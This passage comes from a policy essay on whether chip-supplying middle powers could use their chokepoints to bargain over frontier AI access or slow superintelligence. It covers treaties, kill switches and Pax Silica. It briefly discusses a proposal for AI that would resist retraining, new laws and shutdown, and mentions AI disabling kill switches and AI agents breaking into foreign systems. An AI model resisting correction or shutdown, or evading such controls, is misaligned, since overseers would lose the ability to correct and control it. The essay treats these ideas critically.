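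| Speed of effect | **High.** Deliveries of finished processors would stop at once, and buyers would notice within weeks. | **High.** Accelerators can't be finished without HBM, and the shortage keeps stocks low. | **Medium.** Fabs could run for one to three months on stored photoresist, and longer on stored wafers. |
| Exposure to retaliation | **Very high.** Taiwan depends on American weapons and support, and China could blockade it. | **High.** US troops protect it from North Korea, and both superpowers have a hold on its factories in China. | **Medium to high.** It relies on American protection and Chinese minerals, but has a larger economy and more ways to hold out. |

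## What governments would gain or lose by withholding supplies

Governments that control a chokepoint have often blocked sales to China, but none is known to have withheld AI chips or chipmaking tools from the United States. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, Japan introduced its controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in 2025. American pressure helped bring about the Dutch controls, and Taiwan's listing mostly repeated what American rules already required.

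These governments sometimes act without the United States. Japan tightened chemical exports to South Korea, and Taiwan threatened to withhold supplies from South Africa, both over their own disputes with those countries. Neither target could hurt them nearly as much as a superpower could. When acting against China, these governments have so far done so alongside the United States.

Until 2026, middle powers had little reason to withhold anything from the United States, which bought their products, helped to defend them and sold them its best AI. Their past restraint therefore doesn't prove that fear holds them back, or show whether they would dare to withhold supplies if they wanted to.

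### How the target changes the costs

| | Withholding from China | Withholding from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Likely American response | Approval, or pressure to go further | Blocked components, tariffs, less military support |
| Likely Chinese response | Limits on minerals or cheap parts, as in the Nexperia dispute | Little retaliation, and perhaps an offer to buy the supplies |
| Sales at risk | About a fifth of ASML's; almost no advanced AI chips or HBM | Most of TSMC's, and much of the HBM makers' |
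| What is left to withhold | Older machines, servicing, photoresist, ordinary chips | Nearly everything |
| Effect on the AI race | Widens the American lead | Narrows or reverses it |

By the earlier calculation, a year without new chips would set American compute back by about a year. In July 2025, Leicht estimated in AI Frontiers that the best open models, such as DeepSeek's, were roughly half a year behind the frontier. A year of compute is not the same as a year of capability, and that estimate is old, but a successful embargo could plausibly erase the whole American lead. A government that mainly fears American domination might welcome that. One that fears uncontrolled AI from any developer would gain much less, because the embargo would change who was ahead without slowing the race much.

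Restricting China also has a long-term drawback for American allies, because each new control makes the American lead more secure and leaves them more dependent on a single country for frontier AI. Some middle powers may therefore have helped create the American dominance they now worry about.

### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off its allies' access to advanced AI models. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that less than two weeks later the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It later lifted both restrictions.

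The episode matters because it affected friendly countries and did not involve chips. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* describes jurisdiction as the chokepoint in frontier AI, since the government with power over a developer can also control its models in other countries. Legally purchased chips in a German data centre would not have helped if the model running on them was American.

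Defence ministries had seen suppliers restrict access to other technology. In 2026, at the White House's request, the American firm Planet Labs stopped releasing satellite images of Iran and the surrounding area except case by case. Gupta also recalls that Ukrainian sea drones washed ashore in 2022 after losing their Starlink connection near Crimea, where Elon Musk had decided not to activate the service.

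Worries about losing control of AI became more concrete in the same year, when AI agents broke into computer systems in other countries, reportedly including an Australian government portal. Such incidents give governments a reason to care how foreign companies develop AI, as well as how they sell it. But the states harmed by an AI system may not be the ones that could restrict its hardware. Australia supplies minerals, not lithography machines or processors, so it had little to withhold in response.

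### Which aims could justify the risk

Ordinary trade advantage is the weakest reason to withhold supplies. A lower tariff or an exemption for one company is not worth a dispute that could spread to components, banking and defence. Taiwan obtained a lower tariff in January 2026 by offering investment, without making threats.

Guaranteed access to frontier AI is a more promising aim. American companies want foreign customers, and Washington could grant access without anyone else's consent. The guarantee would be hard to sustain, however, because a new export control can override a company's contract. A supplier's best security is that it delivers chips continuously and can stop if it loses access. Even so, answering the restrictions of June 2026 with a chip embargo would have been reckless, because the embargo could easily have hurt the supplier more than temporarily losing two models. An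 embargo might make sense if a country faced a long exclusion from systems that its economy or defences relied on.

Protection from domination involves much higher stakes, so it could justify more risk. But a supplier would have to act before it was sure of the danger, since a superpower with superintelligence might no longer need the supplier's machines or chips. The supplier would also need more than a promise, because nobody could enforce one against a state with overwhelming power.

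A government that withholds supplies could slow dangerous AI development without a superpower's agreement, but the delay would be valuable only if somebody used it, for instance to make AI systems safer or to negotiate limits. The supplying country would also bear most of the losses, while every country would share any benefit.

The risk this aim could justify depends heavily on what the government believes about AI. Suppose an embargo would cost a country a fifth of one year's national income, and its government considers an AI catastrophe as bad as losing fifty years' income. The embargo would be worth it if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 ÷ 50, or 0.4 percentage points. If losing American protection would also raise the chance of conquest by one percentage point, and the government considers conquest just as bad, the embargo would have to lower the chance of an AI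 catastrophe by more than 1.4 points.

These figures are invented, but they show why the economic cost may not be the deciding factor. For Taiwan or South Korea, even a small change in the risk of war could outweigh a very large loss of sales. The Netherlands is further from any likely front line, so it might judge the same embargo differently.

### Siding with one superpower

A government that sides with one superpower avoids most of these risks, and for an American ally this mostly means carrying on as before. AI Scenarios describes this strategy as the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron wins, controls its artificial superintelligence, avoids a major war and spares its ally. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent.

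Siding with the superpower likely to win is not obviously worse for a small state than the alternatives, although it looks like a terrible bet. An uncontrolled superintelligence or a war between the superpowers would harm neutral countries as well. If a small state can't do much about either, it may as well be on good terms with the likely winner and get military protection and technology in the meantime. Chatham House's view of the Emirates as a valued partner is consistent with this argument. Siding with a superpower also looks better if superintelligence takes decades or never arrives, because the ally will have kept its trade and defences.

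The main objection is that once the patron wins, an ally with nothing left to offer would depend entirely on the patron's goodwill. In a 2026 interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht suggests that a dominant power might want a country's land, a military base or a resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

The wager is also least suited to the states that control the strongest chokepoints. It assumes that smaller states cannot influence the race, which is reasonable for Portugal but much less so for Taiwan. AI Scenarios instead favors a treaty among middle powers to prevent ASI.

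### Chips in exchange for access

Davidson, of Forethought, describes a bargain in which middle powers would keep supplying chips and tools and support American foreign policy. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's.

The argument for cooperation is that the United States and middle powers need each other. The United States might lose to China without its allies' factories, and AI developers earn more by selling to more countries. Davidson suggests that middle powers strengthen their position by hosting secure data centres, using AI widely and buying large stakes in AI companies once they go public. Each step would make it more expensive for American companies if Washington cut these countries off, so the companies might lobby against it.

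In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht treats advanced AI as a multiplier of a country's existing economic and military capacity. If the American lead over China were narrow, the United States could gain more from adding German or Japanese industry than from a slightly better model. He advises middle powers to trade that capacity early for compute, model access and protection, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important.

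Davidson adds a threat, arguing that if the United States refuses access and China offers it, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what governments currently consider acceptable, but thinks it could become more acceptable as they come to understand powerful AI.

Switching to China is the weakest part of the plan. ASML can't build EUV machines for anyone without American light sources, so it could not simply sell them to China instead. Taiwan would be arming the government that claims its territory. Japan and South Korea would be giving up the ally that protects them from China and North Korea. China has the same kind of authority over its developers as the United States has over its own, so it could also cut off a country that switched.

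The threat alone could also damage a government's access to AI. In AI Frontiers, Leicht expects that if AI becomes mainly a security technology, the superpowers will share it only with states that are both indispensable and trustworthy. A government that threatened to supply China might show that it was indispensable but lose the trust it needed. The threat would work better if AI remained an ordinary commercial product, but then the government could probably buy access easily anyway.

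A milder alternative is to threaten to switch to different technology. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes that middle powers jointly build enough AI capability to switch to open-weight models, which users can run on their own hardware, or to European processors based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Switching would not require them to arm a rival. But many of the cheap open models are Chinese, a foundry would still have to make the new processors, and the threat is weak if the best American models are far ahead.

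Davidson's kill switches are meant to deter the United States from breaking its promises. Once it had the chips and had built superintelligence, it could withdraw its allies' access. By then it might not need new chips, which would make an embargo useless. If its allies could destroy existing data centres, the United States would still have a reason to keep its word. Davidson credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions a variant in which the data centres are somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

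A kill switch would probably not work as intended. The United States could build secret data centres without one, or copy its models elsewhere. Hackers might set it off, or a superintelligent system might disable it. The allies might not dare to use it, because doing so would amount to an attack on the most valuable infrastructure of a nuclear-armed state.

Fabs in Taiwan and Arizona depend on ASML to service their EUV machines regularly, so the Netherlands already has something a little like a very slow kill switch. ASML could stop the servicing without damaging the machines, and the Dutch government could restore it if the dispute ended. Stopping it would affect the supply of new chips but not those already installed, so it would come too late against a superpower that already had ASI. Before then, it is a more believable threat than destroying data centres.

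As a backup, Davidson wants superintelligence that would refuse to help any country crush the middle powers. He acknowledges that, to be binding, the refusal would have to survive retraining, new laws and even a military attempt to shut the system down, which would mean giving AI permanent political and military power. He compares verifying that the refusal would hold to predicting who would win a civil war. A government that worries about losing control of AI might consider this arrangement more dangerous than the threat it is meant to prevent.

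Davidson also questions whether a stronger position for middle powers would be good for the world. The world would not have to rely on one country's political system, and these states might press both superpowers to slow down. But more independent powers could lead to more wars and more racing to develop AI, and alerting governments to superintelligence might make it arrive sooner.

### Adoption instead of confrontation

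Leicht and Ball, by contrast, want middle powers to focus on using AI well. Much of a new technology's value goes to the businesses that use it, and most of the world's factories, hospitals and skilled workers are outside the United States. Davidson also cites the factories and workers as a reason access alone might keep middle powers prosperous. Adoption also requires no threats, and it would still be worthwhile if AI progress stalled.

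But a country can adopt frontier AI only if someone will sell it. Leicht and Ball's first open question for middle powers is how to secure durable access, and the Foundation for American Innovation's summary of their paper does not answer it. They also ask how governments would support their citizens if income moved from workers to owners of capital, and from their own economies to the countries where AI is built. Successful adoption could leave a country with a great deal to lose from a cut-off without giving it any more power to prevent one.

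Leicht's advice has changed. In the *Roadmap* he told middle powers not to build their own models, because they lacked the energy, compute and talent. In the 2026 interview he proposed that a group of allied democracies build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years. Proposing to spend that much in case foreign access fails suggests that he no longer thinks adoption is enough by itself. Any such project would need chips from the same supply chain, which would give the chokepoint states another reason to keep production going.

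### Carnegie's four scenarios

These strategies depend on different assumptions about how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe four scenarios, which differ in the speed of progress and in the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They call the scenarios Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

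In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly, and a few developers use enormous amounts of compute to pull far ahead and prevent others from copying their models. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts the best systems, and national security agencies push for tighter limits as the models' cyber and military abilities grow. Winter-Levy sees the restrictions of June 2026 as an early sign of such a world. Some middle powers may do best in it by holding a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

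If the gap is small, threatening to withhold chips to secure access makes little sense, because a country that loses an American model can use another that is nearly as good. The names of two scenarios suggest this, since they refer to adopting and transforming, which require AI that a country can get. If the gap is large but progress is slower, which is presumably the Tiered Access scenario, governments would have more time to negotiate their priority for access, and the superpowers would have more time to replace their suppliers.

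Winter-Levy concludes that chokepoints are useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the most dangerous ones. This is a good argument for keeping a chokepoint but a weaker argument for using it. In Chokepoint World, the United States would also have the most to lose from an embargo and would probably respond most harshly. Most countries cannot acquire a chokepoint in time, and Winter-Levy gives the example of Taiwan, which began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

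### Pax Silica

Most of the chokepoint states joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for protecting the supply chain, while analysts debated how middle powers might bargain with Washington. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded the group in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

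The Netherlands attended the first summit but did not sign until June 2026, together with the European Commission. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* lists Germany among the countries that joined at that month's summit. Taiwan took part without signing, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). Four of the five states with the strongest positions in the chip supply chain are therefore members, and Taiwan, the fifth, takes part as a partner.

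Pax Silica's founding declaration contains very few firm commitments. As published in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, it says the members "encourage" partnerships, "intend" to cooperate on investment security and "understand the importance" of coordinating the enforcement of their technology controls. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no quantities or deadlines for that access and provides no remedy if a member withdraws it.

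A second document, the San Francisco Declaration, followed on 15 November 2026. The United States and nine others, including Japan and South Korea, signed it, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed that safeguarding sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor" and proposed five working groups on topics including supply-chain cooperation, adoption and security. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", with a footnote saying that some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence. The members also plan a joint list of technologies to protect, including chipmaking equipment, Mint reports, citing the Financial Times. Mint adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

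Membership could let the chokepoint states help write the joint list and raise objections before Washington acts. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch government hoped appearing reliable would help convince Congress that existing limits on ASML were enough. *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (The National, 2026) reports that members are also to get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, and that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, has announced a "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI supply-chain goods.

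There is little sign of that voice yet. The MATCH Act kept advancing after the Dutch signed, although negotiators softened it. The American rule on remote access took effect four days after the San Francisco Declaration, which Singapore and Israel had both just signed. The rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore and disrupts chip designers based in Israel. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies seem unable to join the consortia in the main American programme for exporting AI, so partners appear to be buyers more than participants.

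The declaration more clearly affects a member's freedom to use its chokepoint. Helberg said that by signing it the members "say no to weaponised dependency", according to Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency*. He presumably had China in mind, but a Dutch refusal to supply American fabs would fit the description equally well, as would the restrictions on AI models that Washington imposed in the same month as the 2026 summit.

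Pax Silica also makes Davidson's threat to turn to China harder to use. The US State Department says countries can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. Kazakhstan has tested this by joining both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. It has minerals and cheap electricity that both sides want, and it doesn't rely on American troops. Even so, a former Kazakh diplomat described its position as "very precarious".

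So far, Pax Silica has probably tied the chokepoint states closer to Washington without giving them much say over American policy. It doesn't legally prevent any of them from refusing an export licence, but a member that cut off the United States would now be breaking with a group of partners as well as one ally.

### Whether any government has linked chips to AI policy

There is no known public case in which the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan made chip supplies conditional on access to frontier AI or on how safely American companies develop it. The Dutch had a good opportunity in June 2026, when their trade minister was in Washington to argue about ASML and the US was restricting foreign access to AI models. Gore-Langton describes ASML's sales and the decision to join Pax Silica, but mentions no Dutch request about AI access or safety.

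A government could have made such a request privately, and might prefer to, since Washington can accept a private condition more easily than a public threat. The vague promise of access in the founding declaration may reflect such bargaining. But the disputes these governments have pursued openly were about revenue, tariffs, company ownership and diplomatic status.

Governments have probably kept exports of chipmaking supplies separate from AI policy partly because different departments handle them. Trade ministries negotiate export licences and hear mostly from companies that want to sell more, while officials concerned with AI safety usually have no authority over machines or chemicals. Another likely reason is that the restrictions on AI models ended before anyone needed a drastic response. A longer cut-off, or a serious accident traceable to an American model, could lead governments to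 link the two.

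## Whether middle powers could act together

The first government to make chip supplies conditional on AI policy would take a large risk. Foreign competitors could pick up some of the sales its companies lost, and the superpower could direct all its retaliation at one country. Both problems would be smaller for a group of governments. A group could also include countries that make no chips but buy a lot of AI, whose markets would give it a second source of pressure.

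### What a coalition adds

A buyer can often get around one supplier's export restrictions, as South Korea did when it replaced some Japanese photoresist with supplies from Belgium. If Belgium had also restricted exports, South Korean fabs would have had to wait longer for new domestic plants to supply them.

A second supplier that joins a cut-off mainly makes it last longer. An accelerator needs all its parts, so once Taiwan has stopped delivering processors, South Korea does little extra harm by withholding memory. But the United States would then try to move production to Intel, which would need Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist to expand. Countries without a chip industry could help by refusing to resell chips to the target.

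Members could also share the losses from retaliation. The United States can threaten ASML with the foreign direct product rule, but using it against ASML, Tokyo Electron, TSMC and Samsung at once would wreck the supply chain that American AI companies rely on. If Americans stopped buying Japanese cars, other members could buy a few more. The loss of military protection would be much harder to share, because no likely member could replace the American troops in South Korea.

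A coalition therefore helps most with two of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, by making substitutes harder for the target to find and economic escalation easier for members to withstand. It helps a member much less if its main fear is losing the country that defends it.

### The agreement proposed in December 2025

Amadori and his co-authors, who coined the term "Vassal's Wager", have proposed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Its purpose is to push every country into a separate system of inspections that would prevent anyone from building ASI. The main provisions are these:

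1. **Trade restrictions.** Members control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the precedents, since it bars members from selling certain chemicals to countries outside it.
2. **Escalating penalties.** If a country pursues dangerous AI research outside the inspection system, members first tighten export controls. They then move to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
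3. **Escalation in unison.** The treaty sets red lines for research and a penalty for crossing each one. All members impose the penalty together, so the target knows what to expect and cannot single out the country that acted first.
4. **Self-defence.** Members treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim the right to defend themselves against it in extreme cases.
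5. **Entry into force.** The treaty takes effect once its signatories have at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of its population.

The last provision lets a government sign early without immediately having to punish the United States or China. Each government could see from the signatures how many others were willing to take part, and none would bear the full burden until the group was large enough to matter.

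The paper predicts that the coalition would grow after that, because each new member would make staying outside a greater disadvantage. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other. China would have the clearer reason to join while it is behind, but its membership could drive away Taiwan and Japan, which would fear ending up in a Chinese-led bloc against the United States, their protector.

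### Which countries would meet the threshold

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would easily pass the GDP test but badly fail the population test. The table uses rounded estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| | GDP, trillion dollars | Share of world GDP | Population, millions | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 18.0% | 450 | 5.5% |
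| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3.4% | 69 | 0.8% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.7% | 123 | 1.5% |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 1.6% | 52 | 0.6% |
| Taiwan | 0.9 | 0.8% | 23 | 0.3% |
| **These five together** | **32.2** | **27.5%** | **717** | **8.7%** |
| India | 4.1 | 3.5% | 1,464 | 17.8% |
| **With India** | **36.3** | **31.0%** | **2,181** | **26.5%** |
| World | 117 | 100% | 8,230 | 100% |

The group would still pass the GDP test if GDP were adjusted for local prices, with a share of about 22 per cent. To reach a fifth of the world's population, it would need another 929 million people. Adding India alone would be more than enough. Without India, the group could add Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, which together have about 992 million people and would bring its share of the world's population to 20.8 per cent. Any three of those four would fall short.

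So India could demand large concessions in return for signing. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out, the remaining countries could not reach that threshold without Russia, which ratified the protocol in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

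India might not want to join a middle-power coalition, whatever the terms. It has joined Pax Silica, and nearly all its AI compute runs on American servers, so restricting imports of American AI services would hurt India before it hurt the United States. But India does not rely on an American security guarantee. Drezner's *The Middle Power Dilemma?* discusses Michael Beckley's prediction that the superpowers will force other countries to choose sides, and notes that even Beckley thinks India may keep more freedom than most.

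The threshold has a bigger flaw, which is that it does not require a single chokepoint state. India, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico and Australia together have nearly 21 per cent of world GDP and about 26 per cent of world population. They could bring the treaty into force without the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Such a coalition could close large markets to American AI companies, but its export controls would cover few of the parts that matter most. (In practice France, Italy and Spain would probably need the rest of the EU to agree.)

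Naming specific chokepoint states that must ratify would create a different problem, because each could then block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never come into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Requiring any two or three of the five chokepoint states to ratify would be a reasonable compromise. It would ensure that the coalition had something to withhold, without letting any single government block the treaty.

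### Whether the members would hold together

The United States could deal with the coalition's members one at a time. It could offer Japan a lasting exemption from its equipment rules, or give South Korea's chipmakers permanent permission to supply their Chinese factories, in return for leaving the coalition. It could threaten another member with tariffs or weaker military support.

Taiwan would probably be the easiest member for the United States to pull away from a coalition. Taiwanese companies have promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and their government agreed in January 2026 to provide them with another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan also needs American weapons more urgently than any other likely member.

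A critic raised the problem of bilateral pressure in an online discussion of the proposal. One of the authors accepted the point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on governments being deeply convinced of the danger. A bribe would not tempt leaders who believed that even the best outcome of ASI was an all-powerful United States that had in effect dismantled their state. Davidson's essay for Forethought imagines one outcome they might fear, in which the United States produces 99 per cent of the world's GDP.

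Heavy penalties would do little to keep the most exposed members from defecting. Taiwan would fear losing American help against China more than any fine or trade ban. The penalties might also discourage governments from signing, particularly if they expected others to defect.

The appeal to conviction is more persuasive, since frightened governments have made enormous sacrifices before. But it means the treaty can't create much of the political will it needs. Leaders would already have to believe that ASI is dangerous, and keep believing it through elections and changes of government, while American officials told them that the danger was exaggerated or that American companies had it under control.

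A country outside the coalition could also free ride, sharing the benefits while selling what the members refused to sell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says that small countries may hesitate because monitoring other states' AI projects is expensive relative to their economies.

The treaty's trade restrictions are meant to discourage free riding, but they would work poorly at first. The United States and China together have about 43 per cent of the world's GDP. A coalition that had just reached 20 per cent would be less than half their size, so a country forced to choose between trading with the coalition and trading with them would usually lose more by joining than by staying out. American AI services would probably also be better than anything the coalition could offer.

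Members might not agree on what they want from AI, either. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool their resources to challenge American and Chinese dominance. Governments with that ambition could easily join a chip agreement that gave them more compute, but might refuse one that stopped everyone from building the most advanced systems.

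Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July 2026 that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment, according to GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. The Lowy Institute's *Washington misreads middle power cooperation* replies that middle powers are cooperating more while still wanting the United States involved, and that the two are compatible. Both could be right about AI, because governments can share research or coordinate purchases without upsetting Washington, but the proposed treaty would have them impose sanctions on the United States.

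A simulation in *GPS-Bench* (2026) offers weak evidence of how middle powers might align. It modelled 13 participants in the chip dispute that followed the American export controls of 2022, including Taiwan, India, the EU, TSMC and a group of Dutch, Japanese and South Korean toolmakers. Each had goals and red lines based on its documented record. The participants formed 77 coalitions, none of which combined members from the American and Chinese sides, and the middle powers joined the Western bloc.

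When the researchers required each participant to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions passed the threshold. In one type of deal, participants exchanged compute for safety measures, a link that real governments have not made in public. Even then, they did not trade the most advanced technology. Because the simulation is based on these actors' past behaviour, it is bound to favour existing alliances, and it is a poor guide to how governments would act if they feared for their survival.

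### Treating AI research as an armed attack

The self-defence provision has a weak legal basis. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept that a state may act just before an attack if the threat is immediate and there is no other way to stop it. But training an AI system is not a use of force, its developers may have no hostile intentions, and nobody could say with confidence when the danger would arrive.

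Israel made a stronger version of this argument after it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, because it could point to a recognised kind of weapon and a government openly hostile to Israel. The UN Security Council, including the United States, still condemned the attack unanimously.

A treaty among middle powers could not change this, because the Charter takes precedence over other treaties and the United States and China would not have consented to the new rule. The Security Council could authorise force, but both superpowers have a veto. The provision might still have some political value, since it would warn developers and make it harder for members to claim later that they had never considered force. Export controls and sanctions would be much easier to defend legally, because governments use them routinely and world trade rules include an exception for essential security interests.

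A government that thought it was about to be destroyed might attack American data centres despite a weak legal case, but the military problem would stop it in most cases. An attack by a coalition would be as reckless as an attack by one state if the coalition's members did not trust each other to share the consequences.

### When sanctions come too late

The proposal concedes that even complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believes that ASI is close. A government that expects total victory within a few years could accept a terrible recession until then. In the online discussion, the critic estimated that this danger would arise two to five years before leaders expect ASI.

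The author replied that the more extreme provisions exist for this reason, and that it would be surprising if governments could set up the coalition quickly enough to avoid using any of the penalties. If they acted late, sanctions might slow the superpowers' AI programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which the author thinks would have a good chance of working.

Sanctions could gain some time, especially if they stopped the supply of finished processors. But the reply then relies on military threats, which are the weakest part of the plan. The coalition would do better to use its economic power early, but treaties take a long time to come into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years after countries began signing it, even though it did not require them to impose an embargo on the United States.

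Early on, governments would also have little evidence of danger, though a visible disaster could change that quickly. The best chance of joint action may therefore be to have a treaty ready for governments to sign after such a disaster, provided the disaster does not come too late.

### MIRI's agreement

Other proposals start with the superpowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, describes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. Amadori and colleagues suggest it as one of the inspection systems their coalition could push countries to join.

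The agreement bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model released in late 2024. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that inspectors can monitor. The agreement also restricts research into better algorithms.

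An Executive Council makes the main decisions, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Both must agree before the council acts, and either can veto a decision by the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands and Taiwan would be obvious candidates. Until then, other states can only join discussions when the council invites them.

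The agreement would require a lot of work from chokepoint states. The technical body would monitor the production of processors and high-bandwidth memory, as well as testing, packaging and assembly, and would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared facility. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would need the body's authorisation to sell AI chips or the machines for making them.

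For the Dutch government, this would mean giving the final say over ASML's exports to an organisation in which Washington and Beijing each had a veto. TSMC would have inspectors in its fabs and could lose much of its most profitable business. The council's members would fund its regular budget, but the agreement does not promise to compensate countries for lost sales.

Taiwan would probably not sign, because China would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where it accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would solve the diplomatic problem, but Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, would have no vote on how many it could make.

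In a later defence of the agreement, MIRI gives smaller states a more active role and names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the superpowers. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing for safe uses, and poorer ones would get technical help. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions, cyberattacks and eventually the seizure or destruction of their hardware. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters.

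*Article XII* of an earlier MIRI draft also invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify pre-emptive force against ASI projects. MIRI's *Summary* limits this to narrow, targeted operations after other methods have failed. The legal argument has the same weakness when applied to a country that never joined. But the United States and China would at least have accepted the rule in advance, and together they would have far more power to enforce it.

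The plan depends on the superpowers cooperating, which neither has agreed to do on these terms. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers that enemies have often joined forces against a greater danger, as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists did against Japan. It also argues that deterrence alone would fail, because some people want the rewards of superintelligence too badly for any threat to stop them. That is a fair criticism of Amadori's treaty, which relies on frightening governments into compliance. The analogy with wartime China is weaker, because many officials are still not sure that superintelligence is possible, while the Chinese factions could see the Japanese army.

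### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments raise a shared limit on AI capabilities step by step, pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI at that level to work on making superintelligence safe.

Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that each side could audit. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. China might agree because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

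Alexander thinks that controlling new chips would be easy, because the important designers and factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The superpowers would tell the factories whom to supply, and send inspectors. Other countries would join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produced. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. The quoted phrases are his, not the plan's.

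This probably underestimates the chokepoint states. The superpowers would need Taiwanese engineers to keep making chips and Dutch engineers to service the machines, and getting their governments' help would be safer than relying on threats. Still, Alexander is right that middle powers would lose influence if the superpowers cooperated. Much of that influence comes from the rivalry between the United States and China, since each wants a middle power's technology and wants to keep it from the other. If the two made a joint demand, Taiwan or South Korea would have no one else to turn to.

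Under MIRI's agreement, a chokepoint state's threat to stop supplying chips would be almost useless, because the superpowers would already have agreed to stop training larger models, whereas Plan A involves building much more compute, so the superpowers would still need new chips and machines. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version that relies mainly on restricting the supply of compute, and thought that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. That version would give the governments of chipmaking states an important job, but it would hurt their own industries. Supporters of Plan A have also discussed a still harsher variant that would dismantle the chip supply chain entirely.

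According to the discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, defenders of Plan A say that it would leave more companies in more countries with frontier AI. A government that mainly fears exclusion could therefore be better off than it is now, even with little say in decisions. The chokepoint states would do best to negotiate their terms before the superpowers reached a deal. They could ask for seats on the governing body or offer to provide inspectors, whom Washington and Beijing might trust more than each other's.

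### What governments already have

The EU already has a law for responding together when another country puts economic pressure on one of its members. The Anti-Coercion Instrument came into force in December 2023. China had blocked Lithuanian goods two years earlier, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name, and the EU had few ways to respond quickly. The instrument works in four main steps:

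1. The European Commission investigates whether another country is using trade or investment measures to force a policy change on the EU or a member state.
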